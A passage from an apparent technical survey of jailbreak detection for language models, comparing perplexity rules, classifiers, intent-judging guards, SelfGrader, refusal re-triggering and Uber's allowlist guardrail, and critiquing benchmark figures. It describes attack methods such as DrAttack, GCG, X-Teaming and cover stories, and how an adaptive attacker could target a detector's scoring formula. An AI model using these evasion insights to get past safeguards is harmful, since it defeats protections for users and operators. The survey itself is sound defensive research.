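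Speed is the main attraction of small classifiers. Meta reports that the larger Prompt Guard 2 model classifies 512 tokens in 92.4 milliseconds and the smaller one in 19.3, both on a powerful GPU. *New State-of-the-Art Guardrails* (Rajpal, 2024), a product announcement from Guardrails AI, reports 54 milliseconds for the company's own detector, 52 for Prompt Guard and 10 for the jackhhao model. On an ordinary processor, Guardrails AI's detector took 283 milliseconds, which is still fast enough for most chatbots.

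### Asking a language model about intent

A larger language model can assess what the user is trying to achieve, however the prompt is worded. The simplest detector of this kind is the yes-or-no self-check in NeMo Guardrails. NVIDIA's tutorial *Use Jailbreak Detection Heuristics* warns that this can be expensive to run on every prompt and suggests the perplexity rules instead. In the tutorial's example, the rules reject a prompt with a gibberish ending before the application calls any language model. However, the perplexity rules can't replace a self-check in general, because they tend to miss fluent jailbreaks.

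A guard model that is asked a single question has to see through any disguise and reach a verdict at the same time. SelfDefend, a research system, tries to make this easier. According to *SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), it asks a model either to identify the parts of the prompt that break the rules or to summarise what the user wants. It then checks the reply for the word "No", which means that the model found nothing to object to.

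A summary should help because it removes much of the disguise. If a novelist asks a model to speak as a villain, a good summary would describe the prompt as a request for story dialogue, but if an attacker uses the same villain to ask for malware, it would describe the prompt as a request for malware.

Zhang and colleagues tested both versions of SelfDefend in front of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The direct version, which looks for forbidden passages, let through 58% of attempts using DrAttack, which breaks a harmful request into fragments. The version that summarises the prompt's intent let through only 15%, as one would expect, since no single fragment has to break a rule. On jailbreaks written by people, the summarising version did slightly worse than the direct one (29% against 26%). It was also slower, averaging 5.35 seconds compared with 1.73.

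Reasoning guard models take this approach further by working through several steps before giving a label. In the same tests, checking the prompt with one of them, GuardReasoner, added nearly 12 seconds, compared with 0.71 seconds for Llama Guard. The extra reasoning can improve detection, but it doesn't necessarily prevent false alarms. Lin and colleagues found that GuardReasoner caught between 97% and 100% of successful PAIR attacks on three models. It also flagged 38% of the harmless instructions in one collection and 24% in another, which would be far too many for a public chatbot.

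Detectors that judge intent should have the most trouble with a convincing cover story and, if they read one message at a time, with a request spread over several. In the Claude Fable 5 dispute, an accurate summary of the second prompt would have mentioned only fixing code. Because the guard model has to read the attack, an attacker can also include text meant to influence it, whereas a perplexity rule has no instructions for such text to override.

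### Scores from the model itself

SelfDefend and similar systems reduce the guard model's output to a word and ignore how close the model came to producing a different one. SelfGrader, which Zhang and colleagues propose, uses this information. Before a model writes a token, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. SelfGrader asks the model to grade a prompt from 0 to 100, then reads the logits of those 101 numbers without waiting for a written answer.

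SelfGrader instructs a language model to grade how malicious a prompt is from 0 to 100, and includes example prompts with their grades to show what the scale means. It then converts the model's logits for those numbers to probabilities and averages the 20 or so most probable numbers, weighted by probability. If the model gives 90 a probability of 70% and 60 a probability of 30%, the grade for maliciousness is 81.

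A second instruction asks how benign the prompt is, which gives another grade in the same way. SelfGrader combines the two:

> *s* = λ*s*₊ + (1 − λ)(*Q* − 1 − *s*₋)

Here *s*₊ is the grade for maliciousness, *s*₋ the grade for benignness, and *Q* the number of possible grades, which is 101. The weight λ is 0.5 by default. SelfGrader blocks the prompt if *s* is above 50.

Suppose the novelist's request gets 60 for maliciousness because it mentions violence, but 80 for benignness because it is clearly about a story. The combined score is 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × (100 − 80) = 40, so the request passes. SelfGrader would have blocked it based on the maliciousness grade alone.

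Zhang and colleagues' measurements support this. The full system let through an average of 2.51% of attacks across six kinds of attack, with a false positive rate of 1.91%. Removing the benignness grade lowered the share of attacks let through to 1.16% but raised the false positive rate to 29.26%. Removing the example prompts instead raised the share let through to 70.27%. The examples are therefore essential, and most of the work in adapting SelfGrader to another set of rules would go into writing new ones. The researchers used GPT-5 to generate and filter the examples, then inspected the remaining ones by hand.

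They also prove that, with enough examples, the grade stays within a certain distance of the correct one. That distance includes the guard model's own error, so the guarantee weakens if a new disguise causes the model to grade a jailbreak too low.

SelfGrader took 0.77 seconds on average and used about 640 megabytes of additional memory. It needs little extra memory because it normally uses the protected model as its own guard. Some of the paper's speed comparisons are doubtful. It reports 10.28 seconds for Prompt Guard, which is over a hundred times Meta's own figure and much longer than the time it reports for the far larger Llama Guard. Something in the set-up probably slowed Prompt Guard down.

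In one of the paper's adaptive tests, an attacker randomly changes the end of a prompt, looking for a suffix that makes the guard model answer "0". SelfGrader let none of these attacks through, whereas the direct version of SelfDefend let through 29%. This is a good result against a simple attacker, but "0" was not the ideal target for attacking SelfGrader, because it lowers the maliciousness grade but means the prompt is dangerous on the benignness scale. An attacker who knew the formula would look for a suffix that lowered the combined score. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that future attacks may try to manipulate the grading instructions or the logits.

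A developer can't use this method on a hosted model whose provider withholds the logits, but a separate open model can do the grading. Bengali prompts got past SelfGrader most often, at a rate of 11.75%. Most of the other detectors in the comparison let far more through, but the result suggests that the grade is less reliable when the guard model is weaker in the prompt's language.

### Bringing back a refusal

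Lin and colleagues also use the protected model as a detector, but they look at whether it refuses. An attacker usually finds a jailbreak by starting with a harmful request that the model refuses and revising it many times until one version works. The researchers infer that a successful jailbreak is surrounded by similar prompts that fail, so a small disturbance should often bring the refusal back, whereas a harmless prompt has no refusal to bring back.

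The model first converts each token into an embedding, and the detector adds noise to one number in the embedding of either the last token or a randomly chosen one. The detector labels the prompt a jailbreak if the model then starts to refuse, and lets it through if the model hasn't refused after a fixed number of attempts.

The right amount of noise is hard to find. Too little has no effect and too much produces nonsense, but in between the researchers found refusals and normal answers interleaved, with no clear boundary. So they ran an exhaustive search on 30 jailbreaks, taking about an hour of GPU time for each, and checked which tokens the successful disturbances had moved towards. A few tokens accounted for most of them. For Qwen2.5, 59% of the successes lay closest to the token for "aquarium". The paper doesn't fully explain this pattern, but knowing these tokens makes the search much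 faster. The detector tries four steps towards each one and uses random noise only if none of them works.

On three open models, the detector caught 87% to 100% of successful jailbreaks from four attack methods. It caught only 52% to 68% of those from AutoDAN-Turbo, a newer method that combines several strategies for writing fluent prompts. It flagged at most 2% of harmless instructions, which came from two general collections. A fairer test would include harmless prompts that a model is already inclined to refuse, such as the novelist's violent scene or a security engineer's question, because a small disturbance might produce a refusal there too.

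The researchers then adapted PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo to attack the model with the detector in place. The table gives the attack success rates for AutoDAN-Turbo.

| Model | No detector | Detector, ordinary attack | Detector, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 75% | 26% | 33% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 31% | 10% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 29% | 30% |

The detector still helps, but on two of the three models the adapted attack regains some of the success it had lost. Adapted PAIR did much worse, succeeding at most 4% of the time on any model. To succeed here, an attacker needs a jailbreak that still works after small changes. An attacker who selected prompts for that quality from the start might do better than these figures indicate.

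The amount of computation the search needs is a serious obstacle. The search reached about 90% detection after 50 attempts, and each attempt requires the protected model to begin an answer. On Qwen2.5, the average search took 18 attempts. The search can stop early when it detects a jailbreak, but it normally has to use all its attempts before it can let a harmless prompt pass. The full search would therefore run for nearly all users. Running the attempts in parallel would shorten the wait but wouldn't reduce the computation.

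For hosted models, where the developer can't alter the embeddings, Lin and colleagues search on an open model and convert the disturbed embeddings back into words. They add these words to the prompt and send the altered versions to the hosted model. They caught 71% of PAIR attacks on GPT-4.1 and 56% of AutoDAN-Turbo attacks with many altered versions per prompt, but only 33% and 18% with one. They report no false alarm rate for hosted models, an important omission because each additional version gives the model another chance to refuse a harmless prompt.

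The method also depends on the model's original safety training. If the model would have answered the harmful request without any disguise, adding noise cannot restore a refusal.

### Testing whether a request belongs

The detectors described so far look for signs of an attack and have no specification like the one for fast-food orders. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Uber that has a similar specification for inputs, which defines the requests that are legitimate.

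They call the specification a functional boundary. It divides the set of all possible requests, *Q*, into two parts that don't overlap:

> *Q* = *Q*_allow ∪ *Q*_block

*Q*_allow is the set of requests that fit the application's purpose, and the guardrail should block everything else. Nobody can list every acceptable sentence, so an allowlist describes the kinds of request users may make. A travel assistant's allowlist might cover booking flights, comparing hotels and changing a reservation. A request for malware falls outside that list whether the user asks directly or through a fictional villain, so the guardrail doesn't need to recognise the fictional framing.

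A language model drafts the allowlist by examining the application's code, instructions and tools. The guardrail then runs on real traffic without blocking anything, and developers add legitimate requests the draft left out. In operation, a classifier (Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open language model) receives the allowlist with each request and returns a single token, either allow or block. It also checks the application's responses against a corresponding list.

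Pal and colleagues tested different versions of the boundary on simulated messages for four applications (office work, team chat, banking and travel). Some messages were attacks, and others were harmless but out of scope, such as a banking request sent to the travel assistant.

| What the classifier receives | Attacks blocked | Out-of-scope messages blocked | Legitimate messages blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
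| General description of the application | 92.6% | 57.3% | 3.7% |
| Allowlist | 96.8% | 83.3% | 3.7% |
| Refined allowlist | 97.0% | 93.5% | 3.6% |
| Blocklist only | 87.2% | 14.5% | 8.7% |
| Allowlist and blocklist | 99.2% | 96.8% | 8.2% |

The blocklist, which describes what the application must refuse, does badly on out-of-scope messages because no list can cover everything a travel assistant shouldn't do. Adding a blocklist to the allowlist raises the share of attacks blocked from 97.0% to 99.2%, but it more than doubles the share of legitimate messages blocked. Pal and colleagues conclude that the addition is not worthwhile. It might be, however, for an application that can move money.

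These results are weaker evidence about jailbreak detection than they may seem, because the attacks were mostly direct attempts to misuse the application, such as sending data to a stranger, and many came from templates. The figures also combine user messages with application responses, so they don't measure the input check alone. The researchers labelled the messages according to the same allowlist that the guardrail enforces, so the test measures how well the classifier applies the list, not whether the list is right. They refined the allowlist by studying the first version's errors, although they also report a check on separate data.

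The classifier is still a learned component that has to interpret a written description. An attacker can exploit this by presenting a forbidden request as part of a legitimate one. In tests that combined a valid request with an improper addition, the guardrail blocked 92.2% of the messages.

Uber also accepted more missed attacks in order to block fewer legitimate requests. In a separate trial on one of its production applications, the chosen model approved 99% to 100% of harmless requests and 15% of general adversarial ones. A slower model approved only 7% of the adversarial requests but blocked up to 4% of the harmless ones. Pal and colleagues report that, in production, the guardrail blocks fewer than 1% of legitimate requests and allows fewer than 2% of those it should block.

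The check is fast for a language model of this size. About 93% of its input is the same for every request, so the server can process that part once and reuse the result. On a single accelerator, the median delay was between 19 and 25 milliseconds, and 90% of calls finished within about 61 milliseconds, excluding network and application overhead.

An allowlist suits an application with a narrow purpose. It would exclude very little in a general chatbot, where almost any subject is in scope. A coding assistant falls in between, because writing malware is programming and a disguised request for it may look like ordinary work. Persona Guardrail also judges each message separately, though Pal and colleagues plan to add checks on whole conversations.

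### Access, delay and blind spots

The delays below come from different hardware and different prompts, so only the large differences between them mean much.

| Detector | Signal | Access needed | Delay | Expected blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length rule (NeMo) | Long, predictable text | Prompt and a small open model | About 0.1 s on a GPU, 2 s without | Short jailbreaks, gibberish |
| Prefix and suffix rule (NeMo) | Gibberish at either end | Prompt and a small open model | About 0.1 s on a GPU, 2 s without | Any fluent jailbreak |
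| Embeddings with a random forest | Similarity in meaning to known jailbreaks | Prompt and an embedding model | Not measured | New kinds of disguise, other languages |
| Small classifier (Prompt Guard 2, Detect Jailbreak) | Learned attack patterns | Prompt only | 0.01 to 0.1 s on a GPU | Cover stories without familiar attack phrases |
| Language model asked about intent (SelfDefend, GuardReasoner) | Apparent purpose | Prompt and a capable second model | 2 to 12 s | Plausible purposes, requests spread over several messages |
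| SelfGrader | The model's scores for a range of grades | Logits of the protected model or a substitute | 0.8 s | Text that manipulates the grade, less familiar languages |
| Re-Triggering Safeguards | Refusals after small disturbances | Embeddings of the protected model or a substitute | Up to 50 or more partial answers | Jailbreaks that survive small changes |
| Persona Guardrail | Fit with the application's purpose | Prompt and a written allowlist | 0.02 to 0.06 s on an accelerator | Harmful requests within the application's scope |

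## Scores on fixed test sets and on unfamiliar prompts

Most published figures for jailbreak detectors come from fixed test sets. Someone labels each prompt in a collection as an attack or as harmless, and the tester counts how often the detector agrees. The usual summaries are accuracy, the share of all prompts that the detector classifies correctly, and F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged prompts that are attacks) with recall (the share of attacks that the detector flags):

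> F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 formula leaves out harmless prompts that a detector lets through. If attacks make up enough of the test set, the detector can get a good F1 score while blocking most harmless prompts.

### Developers' own figures

In December 2024 Rajpal published scores for Guardrails AI's detector and five others, without naming the test set or giving its size. Prompt Guard, the early version of Meta's detector, had an accuracy of 0.500 and an F1 of 0.666. A detector that flags every prompt in a set that is half attacks gets this result, because its precision is 0.5 and its recall is 1, which gives an F1 of 0.667.

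Prompt Guard must have cleared almost no harmless prompts. When half of all verdicts are wrong, F1 can reach 0.666 only if correctly flagged attacks make up about half of all prompts, and those attacks then account for all the correct verdicts.

The rate of false alarms from Meta's classifier varied between datasets. Galinkin and Sablotny found that it flagged 2% of the harmless prompts in ToxicChat, 20% in their own test set and 51% in JailbreakHub. Guardrails AI may have counted prompts as jailbreaks when the classifier gave them a label that Meta later dropped. That would have produced many false alarms, but Rajpal doesn't say whether Guardrails AI did this.

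Prompt Guard's scores suggest an evenly split test set. On that assumption, one can work back from the other detectors' accuracy and F1 to the two rates a developer needs:

| Detector | Accuracy | F1 | Attacks caught (calculated) | Harmless prompts flagged (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails AI | 0.815 | 0.815 | 82% | 19% |
| Anthropic (model not named) | 0.784 | 0.810 | 92% | 35% |
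| Microsoft | 0.755 | 0.733 | 67% | 16% |
| zhx123 | 0.719 | 0.750 | 84% | 40% |
| jackhhao | 0.620 | 0.707 | 92% | 68% |
| Prompt Guard | 0.500 | 0.666 | 100% | 100% |

Guardrails AI's detector did best on both published scores. But at these rates, it would catch about 82 of the 100 attacks in the earlier example of 100,000 prompts, and it would flag nearly 19,000 harmless prompts. The real number of false alarms might be much lower, because people who build test sets often choose harmless prompts that look suspicious.

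The 0.815 most likely describes Detect Jailbreak, Guardrails AI's free validator, as it stood in December 2024, since Rajpal calls the new detector open source and places it in the same catalogue as this validator. The validator's page links to Rajpal's announcement but gives no scores, and it credits the work of jackhhao. The model card for jackhhao's *jailbreak-classifier* describes a version of BERT, a small language model, fine-tuned on the jackhhao data set. That model is listed separately in Rajpal's comparison with a much lower score, so the 0.815 can't belong to it alone. The validator may combine it with other models, such as Catrambone's prefilter. Neither the validator's page nor the announcement lists the components or the threshold used in the test, so a developer who installs the validator today can't assume the same performance.

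NVIDIA states on its model card that its random forest detector makes errors on "less than 1% of evaluated examples". It also reports that the detector misses 4.35% of the jailbreaks in JailbreakHub and flags 0.42% of the harmless prompts. The overall error rate can be below 1% because harmless prompts far outnumber jailbreaks. The reported rates match 29 misses among 666 jailbreaks and 24 false alarms among 5,721 harmless prompts, or 53 errors in 6,387 prompts (0.8%). A program that never flagged anything would be wrong on only 10% of the same prompts.

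NVIDIA's card gives these same counts, 666 jailbreaks and 5,721 harmless prompts, for one of the detector's training sets. The card calls that set WildJailbreak, so this may be a mistake, but it may also mean that NVIDIA tested the detector on prompts it had already seen. Overlap with the training data probably also explains why Galinkin and Sablotny's detector had an F1 of 0.960 on JailbreakHub but 0.833 on held-out prompts from its own data, when a detector normally does worse on an outside collection. Most of the training data came from the researchers who compiled JailbreakHub.

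### Leaving out one source at a time

Researchers usually mix prompts from many sources, train a detector on most of them and test it on the rest. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much this inflates a detector's scores. Fomin used 18 data sets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious, including jailbreaks, prompt injections and plainly harmful requests. The detectors were simple classifiers that took as input a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a prompt.

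Fomin reports AUC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A classifier on Llama-3.1-8B reached 0.996 in the usual setup, where training and test prompts come from the same mix of data sets. Fomin then left out each data set in turn, trained on the others and tested on the one left out. AUC fell to 0.912, which means the share of pairs ranked wrongly rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. On three other models, AUC fell from at least 0.998 to between 0.829 and 0.920.

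The drop varied widely between data sets. For six of them, Fomin could compare accuracy on the official test portion after training on the same source with accuracy after leaving the source out:

| Data set | Official test prompts | Accuracy, source in training | Accuracy, source left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav (jailbreaks and injections) | 10,000 | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap (attempts to extract a password) | 27,728 | 99.5% | 79.4% |
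| Qualifire (jailbreaks and role-play) | 5,000 | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron (ordinary business emails) | 4,000 | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Deepset (instruction overrides) | 116 | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard (context manipulation) | 2,060 | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The two accuracy figures in each row come from different samples of the data set, so small differences between them mean little. A classifier that had never trained on the Enron emails flagged 17% of them as attacks. A developer adding such a detector to an email assistant could not have predicted this rate from an AUC of 0.996.

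### Newly written prompts

Another approach is to write prompts that no developer could have trained on. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. The accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones.

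The comparison is flawed because 135 of the 145 new prompts (93%) were harmful, compared with about 62% of the public ones. A guard model that lets most prompts through will score lower on the new set even if it catches harmful prompts and clears harmless ones at the same rates as before. The fourth column below estimates what each model would have scored on the new prompts if those rates had stayed the same.

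| Guard model | Public prompts | New prompts | New prompts, expected from the mix alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 85% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 83% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 27% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 51% |

The change in the mix of harmful and harmless prompts accounts for nearly all of Llama Guard's drop but none of Qwen3Guard's. Qwen3Guard caught at most 49 of the 135 harmful prompts (36%), assuming it misjudged all ten harmless ones, compared with about 91% of the harmful public prompts.

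Young recommends considering Granite Guardian 3.2 for deployments likely to face new attacks, because its score dropped the least. But its score was already low. Over the whole test, it caught only half the harmful prompts and cleared only 66% of the harmless ones, which would make it unusable in a public chatbot.

Young suggests that some guard models may have been trained on the public prompts, but acknowledges that the results can't prove it. The new prompts are also framed differently. Most present the request as business or research, while many of the public ones are blunt. In one of Young's examples, a person claiming to work for a supplier asks about the process for accessing a company's vendor database. A guard model might reasonably let that through, since an ordinary answer wouldn't necessarily help anyone break in. The annotators agreed closely on the labels, but the guard models'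 developers may have used different criteria for which prompts to flag.

A guard model's score can also depend on the instructions the tester gives it. The accuracy of Google's ShieldGemma-2B ranged from 48.6% to 69.3% as Young varied the template around the same prompts. Two other guard models wrote a substantive reply to the prompt instead of a label in 11% and 14% of cases. Software that looks only for the word "unsafe" in the output would let such a prompt through.

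### ARBITER

*A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) presents ARBITER, a guard model designed partly to cope better with unfamiliar data. It writes a safe and an unsafe interpretation of each prompt, then compares them before choosing a label. The researchers trained three versions, each on a different data set, and tested each one on all three data sets. The table gives F1 as a percentage.

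| Trained on | Tested on AEGIS 2.0 | Tested on WildGuardMix | Tested on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS 2.0 | 87.2 | 84.2 | 71.8 |
| WildGuardMix | 81.9 | 89.1 | 68.0 |
| ToxicChat | 78.9 | 73.4 | 82.3 |

On every test set, the version of ARBITER trained on the same source did best, and the others scored between 5 and 16 points lower. ARBITER still generalised better than most of its rivals, scoring best in five of six comparisons among models trained on the same unrelated source. False positive rates varied more between test sets. The version trained on WildGuardMix flagged 6% of the harmless prompts in WildGuardMix's own test set and 38% of those in AEGIS 2.0.

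The researchers also ran that version on WildJailbreak, a collection of prompts made for studying jailbreaks. The version caught 96.2% of the attacks, flagged 7.6% of the harmless prompts and reached an F1 of 97.6%. This looks like an excellent result on unfamiliar data, with a higher catch rate than on WildGuardMix (86.3%).

The F1 deserves less weight, however. According to Fomin, the WildJailbreak test set has 2,210 prompts and about 90% of them are attacks, so flagging everything would give an F1 of 95%. AprielGuard, the only competing system in the comparison, scored 96% while flagging 31% of the harmless prompts. ARBITER's false positive rate is much lower, but it is based on about 16 errors among 210 harmless prompts, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 12%. Several of the same researchers built both WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak, so the two may be more alike than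 unrelated datasets would be.

### Detectors that age

A detector that works well when a developer installs it may miss attacks that appear later. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) arranged 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts by date, from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month's data and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

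Retraining largely solved this problem. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the unchanged detector caught 95.8% of the jailbreaks over the whole period. A version retrained every week on its own predictions caught 99.7%, the same share as a version retrained with human labels. Self-training did depend on having enough human-labelled prompts at the start. With only one week of them instead of a month, the self-trained detector caught 97.3% at a false positive rate of 0.3%, against 99.8% with continued human labelling.

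These results probably understate how quickly a detector becomes outdated. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from only 76 templates that users had posted and voted on at the website JailbreakChat. The researchers sampled ten a day, giving more weight to popular and rising templates, and inserted a different harmful question into each. The same template could therefore appear in a detector's training data and again in a test prompt months later, with a new question.

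Piet and colleagues also tested types of attack missing from their data. The self-trained detector caught 12% of 1,200 prompts with GCG suffixes and 9% of 1,600 from AutoDAN, another automated method. A separate monitor caught 59% and 40%. It replaces the harmful question in a suspicious prompt with ten others and checks whether the rest of the prompt still draws harmful answers. The monitor needs no earlier examples of an attack, but it starts from a harmful response, so it can alert the developer to a new jailbreak without being able to block its first use.

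### Why the scores fall

This is partly because developers and testers reuse the same prompts. The jackhhao model, NVIDIA's detector and the public part of Young's test all use the jackhhao data set. The security company 0DIN, summarising its own study of detectors, describes the training data of open-source safety classifiers as a small, heavily overlapping pool. Removing exact copies doesn't fully solve this, because it misses familiar templates that contain a new question.

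Duplicates can't explain everything, though. Fomin found that 10.5% of the prompts in the 18 data sets were exact copies of prompts in another set, but all of these were harmless. The classifiers still missed many attacks from the source left out of training.

A detector can also learn to recognise where a prompt came from. Six of Fomin's data sets contained only attacks and five contained only harmless prompts, so a classifier that recognises the layout of an Enron email can label it correctly without having learned anything about attacks. Fomin trained a classifier to identify which data set a prompt came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% by chance.

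It is less certain how much of the drop these cues cause. Fomin identified 14 features that seemed to depend on particular data sets, but removing them changed AUC by only 0.1 points on a 100-point scale, because other features made up for the loss. Seven standard remedies also failed, and the best of them raised accuracy by only 0.7 points. Fomin suggests that the signs of a source and the signs of an attack partly overlap, so removing one damages the other.

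The third cause is disagreement over what the detector should flag. *GuardNet* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which Protect AI's prompt injection detector had an F1 of 1.000 on one test set and 0.000 on 200 prompts from JailbreakBench. The JailbreakBench prompts are plain requests, half of them harmful, with no disguise for an injection detector to find. The paper instead treats the difference as evidence of memorisation, since the first set overlapped with public data, but Fomin's results support the simpler explanation. Protect AI's detector caught none of the plainly harmful requests but 74% of the jailbreaks, while Llama Guard, which looks for dangerous subjects, caught 97% of the harmful requests and 29% of the jailbreaks. A test set that labels both kinds of prompt "malicious" will make either detector look poor, and the average will depend mostly on how many of each the set contains.

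Even a collection devoted to jailbreaks can contain several kinds of prompt. Piet and colleagues took 3,219 prompts labelled as jailbreaks in JailbreakHub and removed duplicates, which left 2,674. Only 938 of these were general-purpose jailbreaks that would work with any harmful question. More than a thousand were role-play scenarios, often long stories meant to draw explicit content from a model. Developers whose application forbids such content might want to block these prompts too, but a high score on JailbreakHub may largely reflect a detector's ability to recognise role-play stories.

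### Where a fixed test set is useful

A fixed test set is good for identifying detectors that nobody should deploy. One injection detector in Fomin's comparison caught nearly every attack but flagged 82% of harmless prompts, which is enough to reject it for a public chatbot. Running the same prompts after each update also shows whether the new version misses attacks that the old one caught.

The false positive rate is the most dependable figure a developer can get this way, if the harmless prompts come from the application's own traffic. Ordinary users don't change their wording to set off a detector, so last month's prompts represent next month's fairly well. The sample has to be large, because a detector that flags none of 200 harmless prompts could still have a true false positive rate of about 1.5%, which would block 1,500 of every 100,000 harmless requests.

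The share of attacks caught doesn't carry over in the same way. Leaving whole sources out of training or testing on later months gives a more realistic estimate for attacks that users copy from one another. Neither method covers someone who studies the detector and changes the prompt until it passes. Fomin did not test for this, and Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers didn't know the detector was there.

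## Input checks and output checks tested on the same attacks

To measure what a developer would gain by checking a model's responses instead of its prompts, researchers need more than a test set of prompts. They have to run the same attacks on the same model and change only where the check is applied. Wang and colleagues did this for three guard models in 2025, as part of a wider comparison of nine guardrails.

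### Nine attacks on two old models

Three of the nine attacks are fixed collections: 1,000 jailbreaks people had shared online, the 315 Bengali prompts, and 600 prompts from ActorAttack, which approaches a harmful subject through a series of related questions. The other six attacks start from the same 100 harmful requests. GCG and AutoDAN both use automated search, but AutoDAN keeps its prompts readable. DrAttack splits the request into fragments. TAP uses a second language model to write and revise prompts, while LLM-Fuzzer uses one to vary templates written by people. X-Teaming uses several models to plan a conversation and adjust it as the target responds.

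The target models were Llama-3-8B-Instruct (2024) and Vicuna-13B (2023). Both are small and long out of date, and Vicuna has weak safety training. With no guardrail, the attacks succeeded 23.7% of the time on Llama-3-8B and 64.9% on Vicuna, averaged over the nine methods. These rates are a poor guide to current models, but the differences between guardrails facing the same attacks are more likely to apply to newer ones.

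GPT-4o judged whether each attack had succeeded. A judge model can refuse to grade a harmful response. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a study of combined defences, counting the grader's refusals as failed attacks would have understated attack success by 7 to 9 points for each defence.

### Results by type of attack

The table gives attack success rates on Vicuna, whose own refusals obscure less of the guardrails' effect. WildGuard is an open guard model that can label both prompts and responses.

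| Attack | No guardrail | Prompt Guard | WildGuard on the prompt | WildGuard on the response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks shared online | 47.4% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 6.6% |
| GCG | 89% | 2% | 1% | 4% |
| AutoDAN | 66% | 24% | 1% | 3% |
| TAP | 53% | 57% | 4% | 10% |
| LLM-Fuzzer | 82% | 2% | 1% | 41% |
| DrAttack | 78% | 77% | 33% | 9% |
| Bengali prompts | 25.4% | 25.4% | 18.7% | 19.4% |
| ActorAttack | 23.8% | 23.5% | 14.7% | 16.5% |
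| X-Teaming | 96% | 98% | 92% | 93% |
| Average | 64.9% | 34.3% | 18.5% | 22.5% |

Prompt Guard had the most uneven results. When screening prompts for Llama-3-8B, it let through none of the jailbreaks shared online or LLM-Fuzzer's variations on human-written templates. But it let through 94% of TAP's rewritten prompts, 94% of DrAttack's, 99.5% of ActorAttack's, and every prompt in the Bengali and X-Teaming tests. These prompts probably contain few of the attack patterns it was trained to detect.

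Even the detector's perfect score on the shared jailbreaks is less impressive than it looks. Those jailbreaks came from JailbreakHub, and Galinkin and Sablotny found that the detector also flagged half of the harmless prompts in that dataset.

None of the guardrails reliably stopped X-Teaming. On Vicuna, the attack succeeded at least 90% of the time against all of them, including the output checks. GradientCuff, which uses gradients computed inside the protected model, did best on Llama-3-8B, where the attack still succeeded 64% of the time, but it had no such advantage on Vicuna.

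Small differences in these results mean little. TAP succeeded 53% of the time against unprotected Vicuna and 83% of the time with a perplexity filter. The filter let every prompt through, so the extra 30 points must come from variation in the attack, which generates new prompts each time it runs. A 30-point change in one attack's success rate moves the nine-attack average by more than 3 points.

Wang and colleagues also rank the guardrails by a composite score, which gives equal weight to attack success, pass-through, delay, memory use and false positives. Prompt Guard comes first because it is tiny and fast, even though it let through about 60% of attacks on average. GuardReasoner, when checking prompts, had the lowest average attack success on both models but comes last. For a developer who cares mainly about stopping attacks, the separate measures are a better guide than the composite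 score.

### The same guard before and after the model

The researchers tested Llama Guard, WildGuard and GuardReasoner in two positions. Each guard reads only the prompt when placed before the model, and reads the prompt and response together when placed after it.

| Guard and position | Pass-through, Llama-3-8B | Attack success, Llama-3-8B | Pass-through, Vicuna | Attack success, Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
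| Llama Guard, before | 70.4% | 22.7% | 80.2% | 50.6% |
| Llama Guard, after | 22.5% | 22.5% | 50.3% | 50.3% |
| WildGuard, before | 35.2% | 14.3% | 35.2% | 18.5% |
| WildGuard, after | 15.8% | 15.8% | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| GuardReasoner, before | 28.0% | 13.5% | 27.4% | 15.6% |
| GuardReasoner, after | 14.1% | 14.1% | 19.2% | 19.2% |

Attack success is almost the same whether Llama Guard runs before or after Llama-3-8B. Its pass-through rate is far lower after the model because the model's refusals lower the rate only for an output check. With no guardrail, 76.3% of the attacks on Llama-3-8B failed, and adding Llama Guard after the model lowered attack success by only 1.2 points.

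WildGuard's results on the two models show the same effect. Its pass-through rate on prompts is 35.2% for both, but its rate on responses rises from 15.8% with Llama-3-8B to 22.5% with Vicuna, which refuses less often.

*0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) measured the share of refusals that came from a guard rather than the model behind it. When a guard blocks a prompt, the application returns a fixed message, so the researchers could count those messages separately from the model's own refusals. They put WildGuard in front of two models that accept both text and images, and sent attacks that disguised a harmful request as code or formal logic. Out of 100 attacks, the guard blocked 28 to 30 and the model refused another 34 to 44, so WildGuard was responsible for 41% to 45% of the refusals.

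That share fell to zero when the attacker put the request in an image, because WildGuard reads only text. It rose to 99% when the researchers gave the guard the undisguised request. A guard in real use would not have that request, but Zhang and colleagues found published testing software that supplies it automatically. A developer reading a guard's test results should therefore check what text the guard received.

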